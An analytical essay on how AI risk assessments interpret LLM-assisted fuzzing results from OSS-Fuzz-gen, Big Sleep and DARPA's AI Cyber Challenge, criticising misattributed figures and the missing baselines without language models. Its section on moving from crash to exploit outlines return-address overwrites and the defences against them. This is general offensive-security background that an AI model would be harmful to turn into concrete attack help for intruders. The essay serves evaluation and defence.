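# How AI risk assessments read LLM fuzzing results as evidence of cyber capability

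## Fuzzing, and what language models add to it

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer runs the code on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. The word dates from around 1990, when Barton Miller noticed how many Unix programs crashed on remote commands received during a thunderstorm. According to the documentation of Fuchsia, a Google operating system, he and his students later found inputs that crashed more than a quarter of the common Unix utilities they examined. Fuzzing matters for security because a program that crashes on a malformed file often contains a memory error, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a machine.

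Since 2023, engineers have combined fuzzing with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and code and can read, write and reason about programs. Google's OSS-Fuzz-gen uses an LLM to set up fuzzers, while Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that looks for flaws by reading code. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Official assessments of AI risk, including the International AI Safety Report, cite such results as signs that AI is getting better at cyberattack. But "an AI found a vulnerability" describes quite different events in the three projects, because each divides the work differently between the model and older tools.

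### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Suppose a library reads a simple image format, invented here but similar to many real ones. A valid file starts with four bytes that spell PIC1, followed by one byte that gives the length of a caption, the caption itself, the picture, and a four-byte checksum. The checksum is a number computed from everything before it, and the library rejects any file whose checksum doesn't match. If the checksum matches, the library copies the caption into a space of 64 bytes. The programmer checked that the file contains as many caption bytes as the length field gives, but forgot to check that this number is at most 64. A longer caption overwrites whatever lies next in memory.

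A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, so a fuzzer can't run it directly. Someone has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. A fuzz target can be as short as five lines, but the functions it calls determine which bugs the fuzzer can find. If it calls only the function that checks whether a file is a PIC1 image, the caption code never runs, and the fuzzer won't find the overflow however long it runs.

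The fuzzer also takes starting inputs, ideally a varied set of valid and invalid files. It picks one and mutates it by flipping a bit, deleting a byte or splicing it with another file. It then runs the fuzz target on the result and repeats the process.

Purely random inputs would almost never pass these checks. A random string has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of starting with the right four bytes, and the same chance of ending with the right checksum. At ten thousand inputs a second, it would take about 58 million years on average to generate a string that has both, even ignoring the length field.

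Coverage-guided fuzzing improves the chance of finding a failure by recording which parts of the code each mutated input reaches. The fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and mutates them further until one causes a failure. If the library compares the opening bytes one at a time, a file that starts with P gets a step further than the others. The fuzzer keeps it, and before long has a file that starts with PI. The *libFuzzer* manual, which documents a standard fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, includes a toy program that fails only on an input that starts with "HI!". Three random bytes would match that about once in 17 million tries. In the manual's sample run, the fuzzer reaches new code four times within its first 1,700 inputs and then triggers the failure.

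The checksum is a harder obstacle. A valid starting file gets past it, but as soon as the fuzzer changes the length byte, the checksum no longer matches and the library rejects the file. A partly correct checksum fails like any other wrong one, so coverage can't guide the fuzzer toward the right value. Fuzzing engineers have known about this problem for years and have ways around it. LLVM recommends building the program with checks like the checksums in PNG files switched off. Users can supply a dictionary of keywords, and libFuzzer can track the comparisons a program makes and use them to guide its mutations. Much of this requires someone who understands the format.

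Coverage also ignores most of the values in an input and records only the code the input reaches. A 10-byte caption and a 64-byte caption can run the same lines, so coverage doesn't show that the 64-byte caption is closer to triggering the flaw. This hardly matters in the PIC1 example, because about three quarters of the values a byte can hold exceed 64. A flaw that needed one exact value in a larger field would be much harder to trigger.

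Even when an input reaches the bad line, the fuzzer may not detect the error. A 65-byte caption overwrites a single byte, and the program may well keep running normally. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a checker that turns a silent memory error into a visible crash. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* page describes one that catches reads and writes outside allocated memory, as well as uses of memory that the program has already released. It typically halves the program's speed, stops the program at the first error, and is not meant for the version that users receive.

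The next step is triage, or sorting the crashes, since a long run can produce thousands of them from a handful of flaws. *ClusterFuzz* (Arya and Chang, 2019) describes how Google does this in the system behind OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. The software groups crashes that happened in the same place, shrinks each input to the smallest one that still triggers the fault, searches older versions of the code for the change that introduced it, and files a report.

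### Where a model can enter

By 2019, ClusterFuzz automated every step of the cycle except writing the fuzz targets and fixing the bugs. These two tasks were the obvious ones to try with a language model, since a model that can write ordinary code can at least attempt them. Google (2023) compared writing fuzz targets to writing unit tests, manual work that differs for every project, and noted that the maintainers who have to do it are often volunteers. Fixing a bug can be a small change. In the PIC1 library, it means adding one comparison.

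Models can also supply starting inputs. Given the library's source code, a model might write a short script that builds a PIC1 file with a 200-byte caption and the correct checksum, so the fuzzer starts beyond the obstacle that mutation can't get past. Real programs have many such obstacles. *SoK*, a study of AIxCC (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), lists text patterns, URL encoding and compressed data among the constraints that make a fuzzer's feedback ineffective.

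The model can also read the code instead of searching for inputs that crash it. Anyone who reads the right function in the PIC1 library with this kind of flaw in mind can see the missing check, and a model can propose the flaw and then write one file to test for it. Finally, a model can help with triage by reading a crash report and judging what went wrong.

These jobs are evidence of very different skills. To spot the missing check, a model has to understand how the program can fail. Writing five lines of code that let a fuzzer find it by chance is useful, but it takes only competent programming.

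### Who does what in the three projects

OSS-Fuzz-gen belongs at the programming end. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) sets out the workflow in five steps:

1. The model drafts a fuzz target for a chosen function, from a prompt that contains the function's source code and examples of how other code calls it.
2. If the draft fails to compile, the model gets the error messages and corrects it.
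3. A short trial run exposes crude mistakes. In one case the fuzz target tried to open data in a database table that didn't exist yet, and the model added the command that creates the table.
4. The corrected fuzz target runs for a long time on ordinary fuzzing infrastructure such as ClusterFuzz, and the model sorts the crashes.
5. The model writes a patch. In November 2024 this step was still a plan.

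A conventional fuzzer, not the model, picks the input that triggers the flaw, and a conventional sanitizer detects the result. How much credit the model deserves depends on what the same search would have found without it, or with an older model, given comparable time and money.

The sorting in step 4 matters because a model-written fuzz target can be wrong. In an example from Google, AddressSanitizer reported that the compression library Snappy had read memory after it was freed. The memory error was real, but the fuzz target had caused it by freeing the data while Snappy still needed it. The model correctly identified this cause, but Google still had people review the crashes before reporting any. *SAFuzz* (2026), a paper on fuzzing LLM-written code, reports that OSS-Fuzz-gen's fuzz targets often produce spurious crashes because they give a function inputs that break its rules.

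Big Sleep is a language model agent and works very differently from a fuzzer, although people often discuss it as one. Google's announcement about AI-powered fuzzing, for example, mentions a Big Sleep discovery alongside those made by fuzzing. Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a project at Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's maintainers don't know about or haven't yet fixed. Glazunov and Brand (2024) built Naptime as a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software that let a language model work as an agent. The model gets a source code browser, a place to run Python scripts, a debugger that shows the program's state as it runs, and a way to report success. A separate controller then checks the report, usually by confirming that the program crashes. In the main benchmark tests, each attempt had at most 16 steps, whereas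 a fuzzer tries millions of inputs.

Google Project Zero (2024) published extracts from a run of the Big Sleep agent on the database engine SQLite. The team first narrowed the search by collecting recent changes to SQLite and removing the trivial ones, then asked the agent to look for related problems that might remain. The agent read one change, suspected that SQLite mishandled certain query conditions, and adapted a test that came with the change. The test failed to run because it needed an extension missing from that build, so the agent found a built-in substitute in the source code and wrote a new query around it. The query crashed SQLite, but in a different function from the one the agent had first suspected, and the agent explained the cause precisely only after the crash. The team said that full runs read a little like a human researcher at work, starting with one idea and ending with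 a slightly different bug.

The agent still relied on tools. The crash came from an assertion, a check that SQLite's developers had written into the code, and the debugger reported it. But the agent chose every input for a reason.

AIxCC combined both methods. Its entrants were cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven of them worked for about 143 hours on open-source projects in C and Java. Nearly all the projects came with fuzz targets, so writing those was not the main task. Most of the flaws were synthetic vulnerabilities, which the organisers had inserted into real software so that they could score how well the systems found them. The organisers modelled these on old, known flaws but wrote them from scratch to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

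All seven systems ran fuzzers in parallel, and all seven used models to write patches. In between, the proportions varied widely, as the code review by Zhang and colleagues shows:

| Team and system | What the fuzzers did | What the models did to find flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | Broad search with standard, custom and experimental fuzzers | Wrote starting inputs and mutation code; proposed flaws and wrote inputs to trigger them |
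| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | Broad search with standard fuzzers | Wrote starting inputs; tested hypotheses about flaws |
| Theori, RoboDuck | Supported the agents | Sifted lists of suspected flaws and wrote inputs to trigger them |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | Basic parallel search | Did most of the work, through many separate strategies |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | Broad search with modified fuzzers | Wrote starting inputs and descriptions of input formats; proposed flaws and wrote inputs to trigger them |
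| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | Did most of the work | Helped out, mainly with starting inputs |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | Did most of the work | Wrote starting inputs; proposed flaws, but only for patching |

Observers don't all classify the systems the same way. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a post the security company wrote before the results came out, puts 42-b3yond-6ug among the systems that balance AI with traditional methods, but this was a best guess based on interviews. Zhang and colleagues had the source code, so their classification is the better guide, though several of them come from universities that fielded finalists.

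Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) describes how the company's own entry, Buttercup, combined fuzzers with language models. One of the design rules was "Don't expect LLMs to do things they aren't good at!" Standard fuzzers ran in short bursts and pooled their most useful inputs. Models added inputs to the same pool, some to get the fuzzers started and some to help them reach new code. In a separate, more expensive task, a model explored the code and tested its own ideas about flaws.

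When a language model and a fuzzer share information, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to finding a flaw. In five of the seven systems, the fuzzers received the model's attempts to trigger a flaw, including failed ones, as inputs to modify. A model might write a file that almost triggers an overflow, for example, and a fuzzer might then trigger it by changing the last byte. In three systems, the fuzzers also passed information to the model.

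### From a crash to an attack

A crash means only that a program stopped. The bug may be in the fuzz target, as in the Snappy case, or the crash may not happen again. In its ClusterFuzz glossary, Google calls a crash reliably reproducible if the program consistently fails in the same state on the same input.

A proof of vulnerability is an input that reliably triggers a genuine flaw. For the PIC1 library, any well-formed file with a 65-byte caption is one. Such an input shows that the flaw is real, but not whether an attacker could exploit it. Fuzzing services mostly don't try to find out. Arya and Chang advised against deep analysis of each bug's impact, because it doesn't scale, and assumed that attackers could exploit all memory corruption. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix, but it means that a "security bug" in a fuzzing report is often only presumed to be exploitable.

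An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to gain something for an attacker, such as control of a machine. Suppose the caption's 64 bytes sit near the address that tells the program where to continue once the current function ends. An attacker would write a caption that overflows those bytes and replaces the address with one they have chosen. Modern systems have several defences against this. A stack canary is a secret value placed in front of the address, and a change to it reveals the overflow. Address randomisation moves code and data around in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. A sandbox confines the program even after the attacker controls it. To get past all of these, an attacker usually has to turn a small memory error into the ability to read and write memory at will.

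In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent a proof of vulnerability and ask for a working exploit. They treat this as a separate task because a vulnerability "is not yet an attack". They first had to rebuild every program they took from OSS-Fuzz without its sanitizer, because a sanitizer stops the program at the first memory error and so prevents the exploitation they wanted to measure.

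AIxCC asked for patches and proofs of vulnerability, and accepted as proof any input that triggered abnormal behaviour such as a crash. Its predecessor, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, centred on exploitation but used an operating system made for the contest. Big Sleep's SQLite run ended with a crash and a report to the developers, and OSS-Fuzz-gen's workflow also leads to reports and, eventually, patches.

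A completed attack needs more than an exploit. The attacker must get the malicious picture to a person or server that opens it with the vulnerable version of the library. The exploit must work on that machine, and the attacker must then steal the data or spread to other computers before anyone intervenes. A zero-day makes all of this easier because the victim has no patch to install. If the maintainers fix the flaw before the faulty version ships, as SQLite's did with the one Big Sleep reported, users are never exposed to it.

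## What the assessments say, and how accurately

Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a series of reviews for policymakers. Its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute help run the series. The writers summarise existing research, so the value of a passage depends on how accurately it describes other people's results. Three editions discuss AI and software flaws, and all three use AIxCC as evidence: the full report of January 2025, a shorter Key Update of October 2025, and the second full report of February 2026.

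### January 2025: significant progress, older methods still ahead

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says in its cyber chapter that AI can help attackers find flaws in source code "to some extent", but that "traditional methods remain dominant for now". In the next paragraph, it says AI's ability to find vulnerabilities had "increased significantly" since the interim edition of May 2024, and cites AIxCC and Big Sleep as evidence. It credits AIxCC's entrants with systems capable of "finding, exploiting, and fixing vulnerabilities" in real open-source programs without human help. For Big Sleep, it cites the SQLite flaw, which it describes as exploitable.

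Both statements can be true, since a new method can improve quickly while older ones still find most of the flaws. But the chapter gives no figures for the older methods, so a reader can't tell how far behind the models were. The key points box at the start of the chapter repeats the claim about finding and exploiting flaws but omits the remark about traditional methods.

The sentence about AIxCC also overstates what the contest showed. It refers to the semifinal of August 2024, in which DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on versions of Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika. The programs were real, but the flaws counted in DARPA's totals were synthetic. Together, the systems found 22 of these flaws and patched 15. Andrew Carney, the contest's manager, later said in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that 59 flaws had been inserted, which means the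 systems found 37% and patched 25%. He also listed one real flaw found in that round.

"Exploiting" is also too strong. According to Carney, the semifinal scored only crashing inputs and patches. Security researchers often use the word loosely, and Zhang and colleagues sometimes say exploiting a flaw when they mean triggering it. But most readers of a risk assessment will take it to mean that the systems could have broken into something.

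The chapter also describes the risks from attackers' use of AI as "growing but currently limited". It cites DARPA's account of AIxCC a second time for the point that experts still have to add a lot of specialist knowledge to make such systems effective.

The report also cites AI developers' own assessments, which rely mainly on a different kind of evidence, capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI rated its o1 model low-risk for cyberattack even though it scored higher than GPT-4o. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 had improved only on simple offensive tasks. Both developers therefore described modest gains in their models at about the time the report cited AIxCC and Big Sleep as signs of significant progress. These findings don't conflict, because a model inside a well-built scaffold can do much more than the same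 model in a plain test. However, this means the stronger evidence came from the systems in which the model's own contribution was hardest to measure.

### October 2025: a percentage replaces the comparison

Nine months later, in the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) no longer compared AI with traditional methods. They started from a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly (a confidence of 95% or more) make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027. They listed evidence consistent with the forecast, including evaluations in which AI systems found and patched exploitable flaws or competed with top human teams in hacking contests.

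AIxCC is the only item on that list with numbers. According to the update, "one AI system identified 77% of synthetic software vulnerabilities" and patched 61%, in 54 million lines of code. The word "synthetic" improves on the January wording because it makes clear that organisers had inserted the flaws.

The next sentence begins "As a result" and states that the time available to deal with a flaw after its disclosure has shrunk to days in some cases. AIxCC can't support that inference, because its systems searched for undisclosed flaws. The claim is about flaws that are already public, which attackers can study before users install the patch. It rests only on the National Cyber Security Centre assessment that the update cites.

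Bengio and colleagues also saw significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to carry out a full attack without human guidance, citing the National Cyber Security Centre and Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. They thought people using AI were the main near-term threat, and they left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

### February 2026: more careful verbs

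The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that evaluation and competition results "suggest that the cyber capabilities of AI systems have improved". It adds that evidence of real attacks using AI has emerged since the previous report, and notes that AIxCC's entrants had conventional security tools.

The assessments also explain why such results are hard to interpret. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data. It can also understate the risk if the model fails at a step a person could easily complete, or if the testers don't draw out everything the model can do. Reports of attackers using AI are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because the trend may have other causes.

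The list of evidence gaps doesn't include the lack of a baseline without language models. The 2025 edition called for human baselines, to show how long a task takes a person, but not for a baseline without the models. For AIxCC, the baseline without models matters more than the human one, because every finalist ran fuzzers alongside its models.

None of the three editions names OSS-Fuzz-gen in its cyber chapter, and the sources for the October update's cyber passage don't include it. The most similar work cited is deepSURF, a study of fuzzing with model-written fuzz targets, which the 2026 report cites as evidence of improved vulnerability discovery. The January 2025 report named Big Sleep, but the text of the October update doesn't. Of the three projects, the series therefore relies most on AIxCC, and its most specific claim about AIxCC is the 77% figure.

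### Whose 77%?

The figure comes from DARPA and is the combined result of seven finalists, not one system's score. A flaw counted once if any finalist found it. Carney's slides announcing the winners in August 2025 listed 54 of 70 synthetic flaws found (77%) and 43 patched (61%) as aggregate results. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) likewise credits the discoveries to "competitors' systems" collectively.

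According to an undated editor's note on the announcement, the competition administrator later reviewed the final and counted 63 synthetic flaws, not 70. The finalists still found 54, so their joint result rises to 86% found and 68% patched. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, gives the same correction in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

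The best source on individual teams is the winner's own paper, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). Its results table credits the team's system with 43 of 70 flaws. The table below adds shares calculated from the corrected total.

| Team | Flaws found | Share of 70, as announced | Share of 63, as corrected | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 61% | 68% | 1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 59% | 65% | 6 |
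| Theori | 34 | 49% | 54% | 3 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 40% | 44% | 2 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 40% | 44% | 4 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 40% | 44% | 5 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1% | 2% | 7 |
| All seven together | 54 | 77% | 86% | – |

The submission records that Zhang and colleagues analysed give the same counts for each team. Those records may include some real flaws, which could also earn points, so each team's share of the synthetic flaws is an upper limit. The best system found at most 68% of the synthetic flaws and missed at least 11 of the 54 that the finalists found between them.

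The patching figure has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues count 37 patches from Team Atlanta, of which 83.8% were correct. That is about 31 correct patches, or at most 49% of the 63 flaws, compared with the 61% that Bengio and colleagues attributed to one system.

The ranking is a poor indicator of which teams found the most flaws. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability at most two. 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner but came sixth, largely because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software.

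The counts also don't measure the best that each design could do. Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every task built from Apache POI, a Java library with seven inserted flaws. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stalled partway through. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause was Wireshark, a network analysis program whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. With fewer failures, the best single system might have come closer to 77%, but nobody has measured that.

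The misattribution matters because a reader who takes the combined score for one system's score will overestimate that system. Each design catches some flaws that the others miss, so the combined score is higher than any single system's. Still, a system that finds around two thirds of the flaws in a test like this is impressive, and the joint result is now higher than the one the update reported. All seven teams also agreed to publish their code, so a well-funded attacker could in principle run several systems at once. By Carney's figures, the finalists together spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final.

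Most of the press got the attribution right. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive gave the 77% as the finalists' total, while CyberScoop attributed it more loosely to "the models". Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) incorrectly reported that the teams had uncovered all 70 synthetic flaws, which was the number inserted.

DARPA's own material isn't consistent either. A DARPA podcast gives the old count of 54 out of 70. The corrected announcement states that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", but 68% is the share of all the vulnerabilities the organisers inserted. With 43 patches for 54 identified vulnerabilities, the share of those identified would be 80%. DARPA also announced 18 real flaws, of which teams had patched 11, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which teams had patched 12.

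DARPA's correction dealt only with the number of inserted flaws, since its announcement had never credited the total to one system. The 2026 report again attributes the 77% to a single system, even though it cites both DARPA's announcement and the winning team's paper, either of which shows that this is wrong.

### A placing from another contest

The key-information box in the cyber chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* pairs the 77% figure with a second achievement, a place in the top 5% of more than 400 teams. That placing can't come from AIxCC, which had only 42 entrants at the semifinal stage and seven in the final, all competing with automatic systems.

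The most likely source is a 2025 paper by Petrov and Volkov, who used crowdsourcing to test AI systems' hacking ability. Bengio and colleagues had cited it in October, alongside DARPA's announcement, in the sentence about finding flaws and competing with top human teams. The two results were still separate in that update, but combined they describe an AI agent that found 77% of the flaws in real software and outperformed nearly all of its human rivals at it. No system in AIxCC did that, since the finalists searched large codebases for inserted flaws and never competed against people.

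### The argument in three premises

None of the editions sets out step by step how results like these bear on the risk of cyberattack. To get from AIxCC and Big Sleep to the conclusion that AI is becoming more capable at attack, a reader has to accept three premises:

1. **The model found the flaws.** The reports credit "AI systems" with the discoveries, although an AIxCC entry was a bundle of models, fuzzers and other tools. The 2025 remark about traditional methods and the 2026 note about conventional tools both acknowledge the issue, but neither estimates how much the models contributed.
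2. **Finding flaws shows an ability to attack.** The 2025 report describes the discovery of vulnerabilities as essential for launching attacks as well as for strengthening defences. The 2026 report makes a similar point: attackers' toolchains depend on many of the same methods, automated vulnerability discovery among them. That makes discovery a necessary part of many attacks, which is a weaker claim than saying that whoever can do it can attack.
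3. **Successive results show growth.** AIxCC's teams went from finding 37% of the synthetic flaws in the semifinal to 86% in the final, and a chart in the 2025 report shows o1 far ahead of GPT-4o. A rise like this measures progress in AI only if the tests are comparable. Between the two rounds of AIxCC, the field shrank from about 40 systems to the seven strongest, and the organisers changed the software, the flaws, the rules and the budgets.

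## Did the model or the older tools find the flaws?

When a model and a fuzzer work together, the best way to measure how much each contributes is to run the fuzzer alone, the model alone and both together on the same software, with the same time and money for each setup, and count the flaws found.

In an invented example, a system that combines a model with a fuzzer finds 30 flaws, the fuzzer alone finds 22 and the model alone finds 15. A press release could say the AI found 30, since the system contains a model. An engineer deciding whether to add a model to a fuzzer would say the AI added 8, because the fuzzer would have found 22 anyway. An analyst asking what someone could do with the model and no fuzzer would say the AI found 15. All three statements are correct, although the largest number is almost four times the smallest.

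By the engineer's reasoning, the fuzzer added 15 flaws, so the credit each tool gets depends on which was in use first. It also depends on the budget: if the fuzzer could have found 26 flaws with the money the combined system spent on its model, the model added only 4. For the three projects, the published evidence covers at most two of the three runs, and rarely on equal budgets.

### OSS-Fuzz-gen: a new fuzz target, an old search

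By November 2024, Google had reported 26 new vulnerabilities that fuzzers found using fuzz targets a model had written or improved. The targets reached more than 370,000 lines of code that earlier fuzzing had not reached, across 272 C and C++ projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

The best-known find was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Google thought the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-9143, had probably been there for two decades and couldn't have been found with existing human-written fuzz targets. Google described the flaw as one of the first in critical software that LLMs had discovered.

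The model wrote a small program, called a fuzz target, and a conventional fuzzer used it to find a flaw in OpenSSL. Someone who credits the older tools can point out that the fuzzer did the searching and that the model never suspected a flaw. But no human had written that fuzz target, and the fuzzer would not have found the flaw with the existing ones, so by the engineer's measure the model added the whole find.

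But that measure compares new fuzz targets with old ones, so some of the benefit may come from adding new targets rather than from the model. In the cJSON library, a model-written fuzz target found a flaw in a function that a human-written one already tested. Google explained that running every line of a function doesn't exercise every state it can be in, so it helps to keep adding different fuzz targets. A second human-written target might have found the flaw too. Google didn't report what engineers would have found by writing new fuzz targets for the same projects.

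The 26 flaws are also few compared with the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix in eight years, although Google expected there were more among the crashes nobody had reviewed. The result is good evidence that models can do a tedious programming job across hundreds of projects, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise a vulnerability.

### Big Sleep: a model's search and a small baseline

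In Big Sleep, the model searched for flaws, and the team tested whether a fuzzer could have done the same. The 2024 SQLite flaw involved a field that normally holds a column number but uses −1 for a special case. One function didn't handle the −1 and wrote outside its array.

Google Project Zero found that fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because OSS-Fuzz tested a build of SQLite without the extension that contained the faulty function, and another fuzz target used an older version of the function without the flaw. So the team ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the same program it had given the agent, after checking that the starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL still hadn't found the flaw. The team concluded that AFL could find it quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query, because code coverage gave little guidance.

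The 150 CPU-hours of AFL fuzzing are a real baseline but a small one, since a 16-core machine gets through them in less than ten hours. As the team acknowledged, AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, because most mutated queries aren't valid SQL and SQLite rejects them immediately. The team didn't say what the agent's runs cost or how many found nothing, so we can't compare the budgets.

In 2024, Google Project Zero judged that a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as its own experimental agent, which ran Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such a fuzzer might, for example, generate only valid SQL. The team knew both methods well but based this comparison on judgement and did not measure it.

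In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, using clues from the company's threat intelligence staff. Later that year, Big Sleep found CVE-2025-10892, a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. One of V8's compilers stored a count in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535, and a program with enough local variables could exceed that limit.

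In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) used the flaw Big Sleep found as a starting point for their own agent, AFuzz, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AFuzz reads an old bug report, works out the underlying mistake, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and writes programs to test its guesses. In this case, it identified a similar 16-bit count in a different V8 compiler. The original trigger was written in JavaScript and the new one in WebAssembly, so a fuzzer that mutated the original would have had little chance of producing the new one.

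In about a month, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, three of them already known to the developers. Four earned bounties, worth $35,000 in total. Park and Yun argue that fuzzers rarely find such logic errors, because many don't cause a crash, but they didn't run a conventional fuzzer for comparison. They did test how much the old bug reports helped. On about $1,000 per run, AFuzz found 3, 2 and 4 bugs with the reports at three levels of reasoning effort, and 1, 1 and 0 without them. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a good deal of the agent's success came from knowing what kind of mistake to look for.

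### AIxCC: what fuzzing alone could find

AIxCC has the best baseline of the three projects, because Zhang and colleagues ran one after the final. They ran a fuzzing setup without a language model on the fuzz targets that could reach the 63 inserted flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per target. They did this three times, for a total of 8,906 CPU-hours, and counted a flaw as found if any run detected it.

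| Language | Inserted flaws | Fuzzing alone found | Only the finalists found | Nobody found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The finalists found 54 flaws between them. Fuzzing missed 22 of these, so a plain fuzzer could have found the other 32, or about 59%. It also found two flaws that all the finalists missed.

That share depends heavily on the choice of flaws. Fuzzing did far worse on Java, where inputs often must follow stricter formats such as XML. In three C projects, the organisers had made most of the flaws easy to find so that they could test patching and the sorting of duplicates. With fewer easy flaws, fuzzing's share would have been lower.

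The baseline favors fuzzing in one way, because the researchers ran it only where they knew there was a flaw and without the breakdowns that affected the real systems. But it may understate what fuzzing can find. Zhang and colleagues note that longer runs, a different fuzzer or the teams' private collections of starting inputs might have caught more. The 22 extra flaws are also the combined total from seven systems, six of which each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed.

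Of those 22 flaws, 15 were in tasks that gave the systems a recent code change to examine, which greatly narrowed the search. Others were behind obstacles such as compressed data, which random changes almost never get past. Zhang and colleagues credit the extra finds largely to language models. Models were the most common addition to basic fuzzing, and three teams that added little else still found several flaws that fuzzing had missed. Two teams also built fuzzers that steer toward chosen code, but these produced no unique finds in the code-change tasks.

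This inference is sensible, but nobody reran a finalist's system with its models switched off. Zhang and colleagues say the most accurate approach would be to move the teams' techniques to one platform and test them under controlled budgets, but that this was too expensive for their study.

### What the teams say about their own systems

In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug, confirms that the team's models had only a supporting role in the search. The team spent $1,100 on models and found 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400 on models.

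Trail of Bits, which also relied on conventional fuzzers, spent $21,100 on models and found 28 flaws. Trail of Bits (2025) still called LLMs "money well-spent" and noted that the top two teams had spent the most on them. Neither comparison proves much, because the model bills include patching, which earned most teams more points than finding flaws, and because Trail of Bits' system stalled partway through the final.

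At the other extreme, the website of the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain lists among its competition results that LLM strategies found nearly all its proofs of vulnerability. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the team's paper, makes this claim only about the three unscored practice rounds, in which libFuzzer contributed only one or two proofs. It doesn't give a similar breakdown for the 28 flaws the system found in the final.

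Even for the practice rounds, the count doesn't show what fuzzing would have missed. The system produced most of its proofs within 30 minutes, so a fuzzer that needed two hours to reach the same flaw would get no credit. The fuzzing was also deliberately minimal. LibFuzzer was the only fuzzer, and the system deleted saved inputs after ten minutes, even though a fuzzer makes progress by building on them. Sheng and colleagues think they probably missed some flaws by not using other fuzzers.

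*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that pairs model analysis with coverage-guided fuzzing. The system found 36 of 40 flaws on a benchmark from the AIxCC final and 41 new flaws in other projects. Both counts are totals for the combined system, like the 30 in the invented example.

### How strong is the case for traditional tools?

The researchers who credit traditional tools don't go as far as saying that those tools produced most of the gains. The Big Sleep team made a prediction about a fuzzer it hadn't built. Lkmidas explains how one successful system worked, but doesn't estimate what that system would have found without its models. Zhang and colleagues say that a system that reliably applied standard techniques could have finished in the top three at AIxCC, but those techniques included a language model that wrote patches.

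None of them measured how much of the improvement came from traditional tools. The AIxCC baseline supports the claim that fuzzing alone could have found most of the flaws, but the improvement consists of the flaws that fuzzing missed. The evidence suggests that the models, rather than the older tools, found those.

A related argument is that the credit belongs to the scaffold. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a very small language model (1.2 billion parameters) on a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. The full system, which included AddressSanitizer, hand-written starting inputs and rules that matched suspicious code patterns, found all nine. Without the rules and the hand-written inputs, the model triggered none of the flaws, though it pointed to the right line for two.

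In this experiment, conventional tools clearly did almost all the work of finding the flaws, and a report that credited the model with all nine would be badly wrong. But the researchers had developed the scaffold against the same nine flaws, and they tested only one size of model. They say they aren't claiming that systems matter more than models. For evidence from stronger models, Riegler and colleagues cite the study AgentFlow, which reports that success on a set of computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% as the scaffold changed around the same model.

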